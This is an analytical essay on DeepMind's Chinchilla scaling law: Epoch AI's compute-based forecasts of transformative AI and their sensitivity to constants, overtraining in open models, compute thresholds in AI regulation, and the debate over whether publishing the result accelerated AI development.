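Human judges need more text than an ideal judge because nobody can weigh every word against two exact probability distributions. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying k by a "slowdown factor". Its median value, 53, came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and the *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes it as perhaps the most subjective number in the model. With that factor, a person would need about 470 or 740 tokens to tell Chinchilla's output from human writing, depending on the choice of constants.

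To make a forecast, Epoch AI runs the calculation backwards. The staff poll also supplied the length of text over which an AI must pass for a scientist, with an 80% range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 21,000. An average scientific paper has about 5,600. A human judge who needs 21,000 tokens corresponds to an ideal judge who needs about 400, and so to an excess loss of 2.2 / 400, or about 0.0055. DeepMind's formula then gives the cheapest model with that loss:

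| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10³⁴ | 8.2 × 10³¹ |

The two sets of constants come from the same experiments, and their estimates of Chinchilla's excess loss differ by only 0.09, yet the compute requirements they imply differ by a factor of about 330. Most of that gap comes from the number of training tokens required. Under the published exponent of 0.28, the token penalty shrinks very slowly as tokens are added, so reducing it to a few thousandths takes an implausibly large amount of text.

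The compute estimate is just as sensitive to the model's other inputs. Doubling the length of the convincing text means halving the excess loss, which takes 49 times the compute with the refitted constants and 91 times with the published ones. Raising the slowdown factor from 53 to 290, Epoch AI's 85th-percentile value, cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 14,000 under the refitted formula. Epoch AI did try to represent some of this uncertainty. For instance, it gave the token exponent a standard deviation of 0.05, and lowering the published exponent by that much raises the requirement about 9,000-fold.

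### From compute to dates

Epoch AI made two adjustments before converting its compute estimates into dates. It lowered the odds of very small compute requirements, because labs had already used about 10²⁵ FLOP to train a single model without transformative results. It also treated the result as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers word for word. To allow for that, it moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way toward 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. This lowers the estimate in the example above to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP with the published constants and 9 × 10²⁹ with the refitted ones.

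The rest of the model projects how much compute the largest training run will have. It starts with a run costing $61 million in 2023 and lets spending grow quickly to a ceiling set as a share of world output. It then accounts for improvements in chips and multiplies by improvements in algorithms to get "effective compute", the amount that would have been needed if algorithms had not improved. The rate of algorithmic improvement is a guess adapted from computer vision, where efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year. In the model, transformative AI arrives as soon as effective compute passes the requirement.

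With the default settings, the chance of that is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median year is 2029, two decades before Cotra's original median. There is a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2084. The long tail comes partly from the limits on spending and algorithmic progress. If a simulated requirement is still out of reach when growth slows, the wait can be very long.

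Epoch AI called its parameter values "illustrative and highly speculative guesses", noted that DeepMind's law came from internet text rather than scientific writing, and asked readers not to take the output as its overall view. Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the slowdown factor and the required length of text, and some of these moved the median decades later. They could not move it much earlier, because the model already accounts for the fact that transformative AI had not arrived.

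### Is imitating a scientist the same as doing science?

A scientific paper shows little of the work that came before it, such as choosing the question, running the experiment, and starting again after finding that the first result was an artifact. A model can learn to write papers that look right without being able to do any of that work.

Barnett and Besiroglu's assumption deals with this problem if the judge is ideal. If a model's papers reported false results more often than people's do, a judge who knew the exact probabilities would eventually notice the difference. The slowdown factor weakens this defense because it assumes that human judges miss the same fraction of every kind of evidence. In practice, people quickly spot clumsy prose but are slow to spot a fabricated measurement, so a model may pass for a scientist while still reporting false measurements. The loss has a similar weakness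 because it averages over all tokens, giving the number that reports an experiment's outcome no more weight than any other token.

In other ways, imitation is too strict a test. A model could make real discoveries and still fail because it had a recognizable style or wrote better papers than people do. This is one reason for calling the requirement an upper bound. But if an incompetent scientist can produce convincing text, the requirement may not be an upper bound.

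To recognize the model in the example, a forecaster would also have to know E, the irreducible loss, to within a few thousandths, because the example requires an excess loss of about 0.0055. DeepMind's published estimate of E and the refitted one differ by 0.127. Even the smaller compute requirement in the table is over 100 million times what Chinchilla used, so it depends on the fitted curve keeping its shape over eight orders of magnitude.

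*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much the forecast depends on the model's core assumption. It puts predictions about spending and algorithmic progress from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, into Epoch AI's model. The model still produces transformative AI by 2070, though the forecasters themselves had put the chance of that below 20%. The post concludes that they would very likely reject the model's assumptions. Their disagreement with Epoch AI was therefore mostly about whether enough imitation amounts to transformative AI, and only partly about how fast compute would grow.

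Sceptics can also point to later models. A method that estimates ability from pretraining loss would have shown almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, because OpenAI's gains in that period came from reinforcement learning. This makes an upper bound less useful for predicting dates but doesn't refute it, since reinforcement learning is the kind of route requiring less compute that Epoch AI had in mind.

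### Epoch AI's correction

In April 2024, four Epoch AI researchers, including Barnett and Besiroglu, found that DeepMind's constants were wrong. They warned in their announcement that results built on the old constants might need revision, including their own. They named Epoch AI's upper bound on the compute needed to replace human researchers, its analysis of how labs trade training costs against running costs, and David Owen's attempt to predict benchmark scores from model size and data.

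Epoch AI corrected the formula but, as far as the public change log shows, did not update the forecast. It had fixed several other problems in the interactive model during 2023, including a bug that occasionally produced absurdly low requirements. In January 2024 it stopped scaling the results as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century. The last entry is from March 2024, six weeks before the replication, and says that Epoch AI switched off the interactive controls because of a website redesign. The page still lists the old exponents and the median of 2029. It also gives A, the constant in the parameter penalty, as 306, while DeepMind's paper gives 406. If the simulation uses 306, this apparent error alone cuts the requirement in the example by more than half.

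Better constants would bring the forecast forward, as *Now this is forecasting* also concluded, though probably not by much. After Epoch AI's adjustment for the upper bound, the two sets of constants differ by a factor of about 63 in the worked example. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and covers that difference in under two years. While growth stays exponential, large errors in compute become small errors in time, so a forecast can have a reasonable-looking median even when the compute requirement behind it is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The same factor of 63 would matter far more once growth slowed.

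### What forecasters rely on in 2026

By 2026 forecasters had years of evidence about what AI systems could do at work, and they relied on it much more than on arguments from brains or imitation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, bases its forecasts on a milestone called the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

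Its original model used "time horizons" measured by METR. A time horizon is the length of programming task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI model can complete about half the time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that these horizons set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. Much like the Direct Approach, the forecast sets a threshold in effective compute and projects when labs will cross it. But its threshold comes from tasks that AI models have completed, whereas Epoch AI used a formula for loss and a guess about human judges.

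The later updates moved further from scaling laws. The title of the Q2.5 post lists "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up its users' work, and revenue as its new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The update's authors all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* uses a similar mix of evidence. None of its seven exhibits is a scaling law for loss; they include revenue, METR's graph, AI's contribution to building AI, a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI and AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

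Measuring uplift avoids the main objection to the Direct Approach, because it counts work that AI has helped to finish. It is also what forecasters need to measure under the lower bar Cotra set in 2022, when she decided that automating AI research would be enough. But a single lab's speed-up is hard to measure from outside and may not carry over to the parts of research that still need people. To predict how quickly the speed-up will grow, forecasters still have to extrapolate, with no better theory than Kaplan's team had in 2020.

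Forecasting models still use scaling laws for loss in one place. Any forecast that uses effective compute needs an exchange rate between better algorithms and more chips, and loss formulas are a common way to estimate it. Ho and colleagues, for example, got their eight-month halving time by fitting a version of DeepMind's formula. A constant rate like that lets a forecasting model multiply chips by algorithms to get a single number. But the gain from Chinchilla grows with scale. If many other improvements do too, some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms would slow down if labs stopped building bigger models.

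## Did it let more people build and run strong models?

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, and most of the memory and computation a model needs after training depends on its size. To run a model, a computer must hold all its parameters in memory and do about two operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular job, takes about six operations, like any other training.

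| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.76 × 10²³ | 5.76 × 10²³ |
| Memory for the parameters, at 16 bits each | 560 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |
| 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold them | 7 | 2 |
| Operations per token when running | 560 billion | 140 billion |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |

Running Gopher on a trillion tokens takes 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as training it took, while running Chinchilla on the same number takes 1.4 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues expected Chinchilla's smaller size to make it much easier to use, including on smaller hardware. A smaller model is also easier to copy, both for customers and for anyone trying to steal it.

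A developer who only wanted to match Gopher could save even more compute. According to the refitted formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens has the same loss as Gopher. It needs half the compute to train and a sixth of the compute to run.

DeepMind kept Chinchilla private, so outsiders could benefit only if somebody else built a model along these lines and released the parameters.

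### Training past the optimum

In February 2023, Meta deliberately trained its smaller models on more data than the compute-optimal ratio called for. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) objected that DeepMind's objective "disregards the *inference* budget", meaning the cost of running the trained model. A company that serves a model to many people wants the cheapest one to run at a given quality, even if it costs more to train. DeepMind's rule calls for training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

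The smallest LLaMA model was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 65 billion parameters, on 21. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and ran on a single chip. Its training took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 64.0% when given 64 examples, compared with 57.2% for Gopher and 64.6% for Chinchilla.

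Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a lab should go. They fixed the loss that the lab wants and minimized the compute over the model's whole life:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens that users will put through the model. If it is small, the answer is close to DeepMind's. If it is large, running the model takes most of the compute, so the lab should cut N, the number of parameters, and make up the lost quality with more training text. For a model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters and will process 10 trillion tokens in use, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" recommends 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which saves 28% of the total compute.

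They used DeepMind's printed constants. With the refitted constants, the best model for the same example has about 12 billion parameters, and the saving rises to about 43%. The correction strengthens the case for overtraining here because the compute-optimal model needs less training text, so running it accounts for more of the total.

The formula may overestimate how much very long training helps, though. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and loss kept falling as the ratio rose. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it predicted a larger benefit from the extra text than the models actually got. They tested ratios above 1,000 only on a model with 150 million parameters.

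Meta went further with Llama 3 8B, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the refitted formula, a 34-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But Llama 3 8B costs a quarter as much to run as that model, so the savings cover the extra training cost after about 11 trillion tokens of use, or three years at 10 billion tokens a day. Meta paid for the training, but other people got much of the saving because it released the parameters.

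Overtraining alone can't explain how good Llama 3 8B is. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.02, worse than Gopher's. Yet after fine-tuning, the model scored 69.4% on MMLU, slightly above Chinchilla's 67.6%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) credits the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more varied data and more training. Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones after pretraining, so part of the 8B model's quality came from a training run that few organizations could afford.

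### The open models of 2025 and 2026

Other groups quickly adopted Meta's approach. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) lists about ten projects that reproduced or extended it. The paper also describes its own 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 627 billion tokens instead of the compute-optimal 54 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters (those a model uses on any one token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models with downloadable parameters. By August 2025, recent models of this kind had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

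Most of the table's data comes from an Epoch AI dataset. The active parameter counts for the two DeepSeek V4 models are estimates based on the compute and token counts that Magic lists.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
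| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 680 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2,400 |

DeepSeek and Kimi use mixture-of-experts models, for which the compute-optimal ratio may be well above 20 training tokens per active parameter, so some of the excess may not be overtraining. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total and was trained on only 15.5 tokens for each.

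This design also reduces computation without reducing memory use, whereas Chinchilla reduced both. Active parameters determine the computation per token, but all the parameters must fit in memory. Kimi K2 does less arithmetic per token than Chinchilla but takes up 14 times as much memory at the same precision. Its successor Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), ten times as many as Gopher. The strongest open models are cheap to run for a company with a rack of chips but too large for a gaming computer, whose owner has to wait for a comparable smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the wait was a year or less.

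### Who gained more?

Cheaper training helps small organizations to copy what the leaders have done, but the leaders can use the same improvement to move ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both with one equation:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into compute, and f_a converts compute into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. Either kind of progress has an "access effect" (a given level of performance costs less) and a "performance effect" (a given investment buys more performance).

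Chinchilla made training more compute-efficient. This reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance (the access effect): a 47-billion-parameter model matches Gopher's loss with half the compute. It also improved the performance possible with a given amount of compute (the performance effect), since Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher and had a lower loss.

Gundlach and colleagues showed that the gain from DeepMind's proportions grows with the compute budget, so a university group training at 10¹⁹ FLOP learned little that would improve its own models. The savings in training went mostly to large labs, while anyone who could download a smaller model shared the savings in running it.

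Pilz and colleagues predict that the biggest spenders will discover new capabilities first, and that as costs fall, others will gain these capabilities while the biggest spenders move on to better ones. Their basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of improvements equally, and that organizations use only models they trained themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions favors the leaders, who can raise their spending faster and keep discoveries secret. Relaxing the third favors everyone else, because they can use a leader's model without paying to train it if the leader releases its parameters.

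They also expect followers to catch up once better performance stops being useful, as with recognizing handwritten digits. In direct contests such as trading, though, a tiny lead may be enough to win most of the rewards.

### What has happened since 2022

Capabilities have spread about as the access effect predicts. According to Epoch AI, the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in December 2025 and which anyone can download, used a fifth of that compute and scores 146.

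OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month, scores higher, at 154. Open models trailed closed ones by four months in early 2026, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Chinchilla accounts for only a little of this spread. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The refitted formula implies that correcting GPT-3's balance of model size and training data would cut the cost by a factor of 1.6. The rest of a tenfold saving has to come from other improvements, such as cheaper computing, better data and better software.

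Efficient methods are also not enough to overtake a much richer competitor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference. Inventing better methods probably favors the leaders, since most of a lab's compute goes into experiments and some inventions help most in large runs. Copying the leaders' methods helps, but the leaders can copy too. The most promising way is to train on the output of a stronger model, which might reduce the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

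When models are trained on a stronger model's output, smaller ones fall further short of it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Of two models trained on its output, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

The evidence since 2022 therefore supports both effects. Many more organizations can build or run a GPT-4-level model, and none of them has reached the frontier by efficiency alone. The leaders' spending has also grown, as Pilz and colleagues expected. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

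### Rules that count training compute

Governments that want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them, ideally before release. A threshold based on parameters would have worked badly, because one set at 100 billion would have covered Gopher but missed Chinchilla, the better model. Training compute depends on both parameters and data, so a lab can't avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model for longer.

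Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Such models count as posing systemic risk, and their developers have extra duties, including testing them and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

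President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold that year in SB 53, its law on frontier AI.

Overtraining makes training compute a poorer guide to capability because it uses more compute than necessary to reach a given quality. Llama 3 8B took slightly more training compute than Chinchilla, and more than five times the minimum needed to reach its predicted loss. Compute thresholds will therefore tend to overestimate what such a model can do. They also don't account for how little compute the model needs to run, which matters if the worry is that thousands of people will use it, or that one person will run thousands of copies.

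Better methods cause the opposite error by letting stronger models stay below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 is well under the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and GPT-4 is over it, though DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is about 3% below the threshold. The Act counts cumulative compute, so any later training not included in that figure could push the model over. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the American order would have missed some of the strongest models in the world if it had stayed in force.

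Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason, but it does not specify whether to raise or lower it. If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Ho's estimate that compute requirements halve every eight months implies that a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. A threshold that low would cover many ordinary models, including Llama 3 8B.

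If the threshold is meant to catch only the leaders, growing budgets are a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for this to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were likely to cross the 10²⁵ threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

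Pilz and colleagues give the best argument for watching the largest training runs anyway, which is that dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first. Governments could use that early warning to prepare defenses before weaker actors catch up. Pilz and colleagues think defense may be so much harder than attack in some fields, such as biology, that governments would have to restrict the spread of those capabilities.

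By recent estimates, a government has less than a year between the first warning and a model that anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models on hacking tasks. It estimated that the open model was 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor.

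## Did publishing it speed up AI development?

Publishing the Chinchilla result showed every other lab how to train a better model with the chips it already had. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI wished DeepMind had kept the result private.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, criticized Chinchilla's publication in passing in 2023. His post, written under the name So8res, mostly praised DeepMind. He recalled that DeepMind had been a leading source of hype about AGI from about 2013 to 2016 but had since become quieter, for instance by promoting AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program, much less than it could have. He suspected that it was also holding back some research, and that its restraint hurt it competitively. But he thought it could do significantly better at not publishing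 work that advances capabilities, "and for instance I was sad to see Chinchilla published".

Soares thought that people who insist on doing capabilities research should do it somewhere that can keep the results private, because sharing them contributes to an arms race. He gave no argument about Chinchilla in particular.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues wrote in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of actors capable of developing powerful language models. They worry that more competition would make labs less cautious. If 20 labs are all within three months of the leader, each has a reason to cut back on safety work, and careful labs come under pressure to do the same. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and deploy a powerful model.

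However, Wasil and colleagues doubt that stricter publication policies would much change when AGI arrives. Their worry about the number of labs therefore doesn't imply that DeepMind's paper brought advanced AI much closer.

Both complaints depend on what would have happened if the paper had not been published. It could help only labs that did not already know the result in March 2022, and only until they would have learned it anyway.

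### Did OpenAI already know?

In the second half of 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions at an online meetup. About 250 people attended, mostly from the LessWrong community, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI first insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*. Someone posted a summary, which Altman later had removed. People who followed the event remembered him saying that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use a lot more compute.

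Kaplan's law implies a much larger model. The original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 67 times as much as GPT-3. For that increase in compute, Kaplan's exponents give a model about 21 times as large, or nearly 4 trillion parameters. DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 420 billion parameters, or 2.4 times GPT-3's size. If Altman was describing a slightly larger model with far more training, people at OpenAI had probably noticed by 2021 that GPT-3 was undertrained.

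All of this is hearsay, though. The notes were about 30 short points, many condensed from answers that lasted several minutes, and they left out the questions. Readers who had been at the event disputed some of the wording. According to the notes, GPT-5 might be able to pass the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation), but this was probably not worth the effort. Another person remembered Altman saying that it was technically feasible, but that the effort was better spent elsewhere and OpenAI was unlikely to work on it. The two versions are close, which makes the notes slightly more credible.

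The claim about longer training is less certain. One commenter wrote that Altman had implied GPT-4 would be just a version of GPT-3 trained for much longer. When someone asked whether Altman had said this or the commenter had deduced it, the commenter no longer remembered. The person asking recalled only that GPT-4 would use more compute and not be much bigger. They thought something else must be going on, because the scaling laws of the time made longer training a poor use of compute. Altman had also talked about models that use more compute when they answer, to think longer about harder questions. Another guess was that OpenAI would train the model against modified versions of itself, as it had with its program for the video game Dota.

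The exchange is better evidence about how obvious the idea was than about OpenAI's plans. The first commenter had argued for longer training mostly from facts available to outsiders. GPT-3 had not made even one full pass through its training data, enormous undertrained models had performed below expectations, and models much bigger than GPT-3 would be hard to serve to customers. The commenter had reached roughly DeepMind's conclusion without the numbers. OpenAI's researchers knew the same facts and could also run experiments.

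*Is the scaling race finally on*, a post written a week after DeepMind's paper, discusses why labs had not built vastly larger models. Its author had predicted a year earlier that they soon would, but they kept replicating GPT-3, and nobody published results from a model far beyond its size. The author thought DeepMind's result helped explain this. Labs might have tried larger models in private and found them disappointing. But a shortage of chips or money could also explain the lack of published results, and Microsoft and NVIDIA had recently tripled GPT-3's size without any sign of doubt about scaling.

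If OpenAI did know about the mistake in 2021, one of the leading labs learned little from the paper, and its independent discovery makes it more likely that others would have found the mistake too. If OpenAI didn't know, the paper may have come early enough to influence GPT-4, which was released a year later, and the charge against DeepMind is much more serious. Altman's reported remarks make it slightly more likely that OpenAI knew.

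### Google Brain, Meta and the others

Google Brain, the AI laboratory inside Google, trained PaLM on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. Nardo blamed DeepMind for not sharing its result with Google Brain, but cited no source. The claim is plausible, but PaLM's ratio doesn't confirm it. Google Brain might instead have heard about the result after committing to PaLM's design, or heard in time and not believed it.

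DeepMind probably could not have kept the result from Google Brain for long. Google merged the two labs in April 2023, so publication gave Brain the result at most 13 months sooner.

Meta is the clearest example of a company that used the paper. In May 2022, it released OPT-175B, which was built to match GPT-3 and had the same number of parameters. Nine months later, it released LLaMA, which started from DeepMind's rule. The largest version of LLaMA has almost the same ratio of training data to parameters as Chinchilla. If the paper increased the number of groups with strong models, it probably did so mainly through LLaMA, because Meta gave the model's parameters to outside researchers and other groups then built on them.

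Even Meta did not apply the rule to all its models at once. It trained the largest version of Galactica, its scientific model of November 2022, on fewer than four tokens per parameter because it had so little scientific text. Publishing the rule helps only labs that have enough training data to follow it or are willing to collect more.

There is less evidence of what the other labs knew. A month before DeepMind's paper, researchers at Anthropic, including Kaplan, were still writing as if scaling laws had settled the right proportions. Perhaps nobody there knew otherwise, or they knew and said nothing. AI21 Labs, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all trained their models on so little text that they probably didn't know how much better they could have done.

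The field was moving away from the ratio of training tokens to parameters that Chinchilla found to be best. In the trend lines Nardo fitted to 45 language models, tokens per parameter fell by about a quarter each year, from 16 at the beginning of 2018 to 5 in April 2022.

### How long would the mistake have lasted?

A lab that suspected the mistake could have checked with little compute. DeepMind's small direct test compared two models trained with 10²¹ FLOP each, together less than 1% of GPT-3's compute. The refitted formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.009 between them. But the difference would have been in the right direction, and a lab planning to spend millions of dollars on one run had good reason to follow it up.

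The hard part was suspecting the mistake at all. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, an essay written in reply to a viral Chinese article about wasted compute, argues that any team running Kaplan's study under 2020's conditions would have drawn the same biased curve. That is probably right if the team also copied Kaplan's methods, as Porian and colleagues did when they tracked down the errors in 2024. Their largest compute budget was about a twelve-thousandth of GPT-3's, so a lack of computing power was not what had kept the errors from being found. But Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were trying to explain, and nobody knew that in 2021.

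On the other hand, DeepMind got the right answer without knowing most of the causes of Kaplan's error, partly because it used larger models, which those causes affect less. Other labs were bound to run new scaling experiments as their budgets grew. If they used similarly large models and tuned them sensibly, they would probably have found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, even if they hadn't suspected an error. The mistake also became more expensive as budgets rose, so a lab that missed it in 2022 would have had more reason to look again in 2023.

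Even if DeepMind had not published the result, employees who left could have taken the knowledge with them. Arthur Mensch, a lead author on the paper, left and co-founded Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, in 2023. Confidentiality agreements might have stopped him from handing over DeepMind's data, but he would still have known that smaller models trained on more text do better.

A reasonable guess is therefore that most large labs would have taken a year or two to discover the result without the paper. Small labs that mainly copied published models could have taken longer.

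### What the head start was worth

Using the correct proportions of model size to training data would have helped the builders of GPT-3 or PaLM about as much as four or five months of growth in compute budgets, and Microsoft and NVIDIA about as much as nine. These figures don't measure how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of DeepMind's paper, since the direct effect lasts only until a lab would have found the mistake by itself. Suppose a lab in Google Brain's position would have found it in March 2024. The paper lets that lab reach any earlier milestone about four or five months sooner, or a little more if its proportions would otherwise have kept getting worse. After March 2024, the lab uses the right proportions with or without the paper, on roughly the same chips, so it would reach a milestone in 2027 at almost the same time either way.

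Indirect effects could last longer. Better models in 2022 and 2023 attracted customers and investors, whose money bought more chips. Engineers who might have spent months tracking down Kaplan's error could work on something else. Nobody has measured these effects, and they are hard to separate from everything else happening at the time. Wasil and colleagues list both Chinchilla and ChatGPT as releases that affected the whole field, but they associate hype and acceleration with ChatGPT. DeepMind had no product based on Chinchilla for the public to get excited about, so the paper was a fairly mild violation of Soares's own standard of avoiding hype.

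Publication may have affected the number of labs for longer than it affected the speed of development. A group that enters the field because good models have become cheaper can raise money, hire people and stay, even if it would have learned the same method a year later anyway. But a better balance of model size and training data saved a lab in GPT-3's position only about 40% of its compute, so the savings alone are unlikely to have determined whether many groups could afford to compete.

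Wasil and colleagues were also concerned about authoritarian governments. They argued that because much of the top AI talent was in the United States and Britain, scientists elsewhere would find it hard to discover things like scaling laws unless Western labs published them. This looks less convincing now. DeepSeek has run its own scaling experiments and reported a different exponent from DeepMind's, so at least one Chinese company had the people and computers for such work. But DeepSeek could build on DeepMind's methods, and it is impossible to say how much longer the work would have taken without them.

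### The case for publishing

The best argument for publishing is that people outside the labs were basing plans on a false scaling law. Nardo cites a forecast of growth in machine-learning models by Sevilla and colleagues, who extrapolated parameter counts partly because Kaplan's paper had identified parameters as an important influence on performance. Without DeepMind's correction, such a forecast would have predicted models with tens of trillions of parameters, and forecasters might have taken their absence as a sign that progress was slowing. OpenAI may have known the law was wrong, but it didn't tell the public.

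Publication also let outsiders find DeepMind's mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct the fitted formula only because DeepMind had published a plot of its data. The correction would have made little practical difference inside DeepMind, because Chinchilla was already near the right size. It mattered much more to forecasters, who had used the wrong constants for two years before anyone caught the error. Publishing a result therefore does not guarantee prompt scrutiny.

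Openness had helped spread the original mistake. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law, and labs in several countries then built the undertrained models it seemed to justify. If OpenAI had kept the law to itself, some of those labs might have run their own experiments and done better. Someone who wants AI to progress more slowly could even see the mistake as useful and wish nobody had corrected it.

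The reduction in wasted compute can't settle whether DeepMind should have published, because critics object to the same efficiency gain that defenders welcome. Google could have saved about $5 million on PaLM, along with the electricity, and most people would count that as a benefit. But labs responded to DeepMind's paper by using the same budgets, and soon much larger ones, to train better models.

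It may be more useful to ask whether DeepMind could have shared the safety benefits without helping its competitors so much. Wasil and colleagues stress that labs can publish selectively. For example, a lab can let vetted researchers test a model while withholding the details of its training. DeepMind did almost the opposite with Chinchilla by describing its training method in detail and keeping the model private. Other labs could therefore build on the work, but outside safety researchers couldn't test the model.

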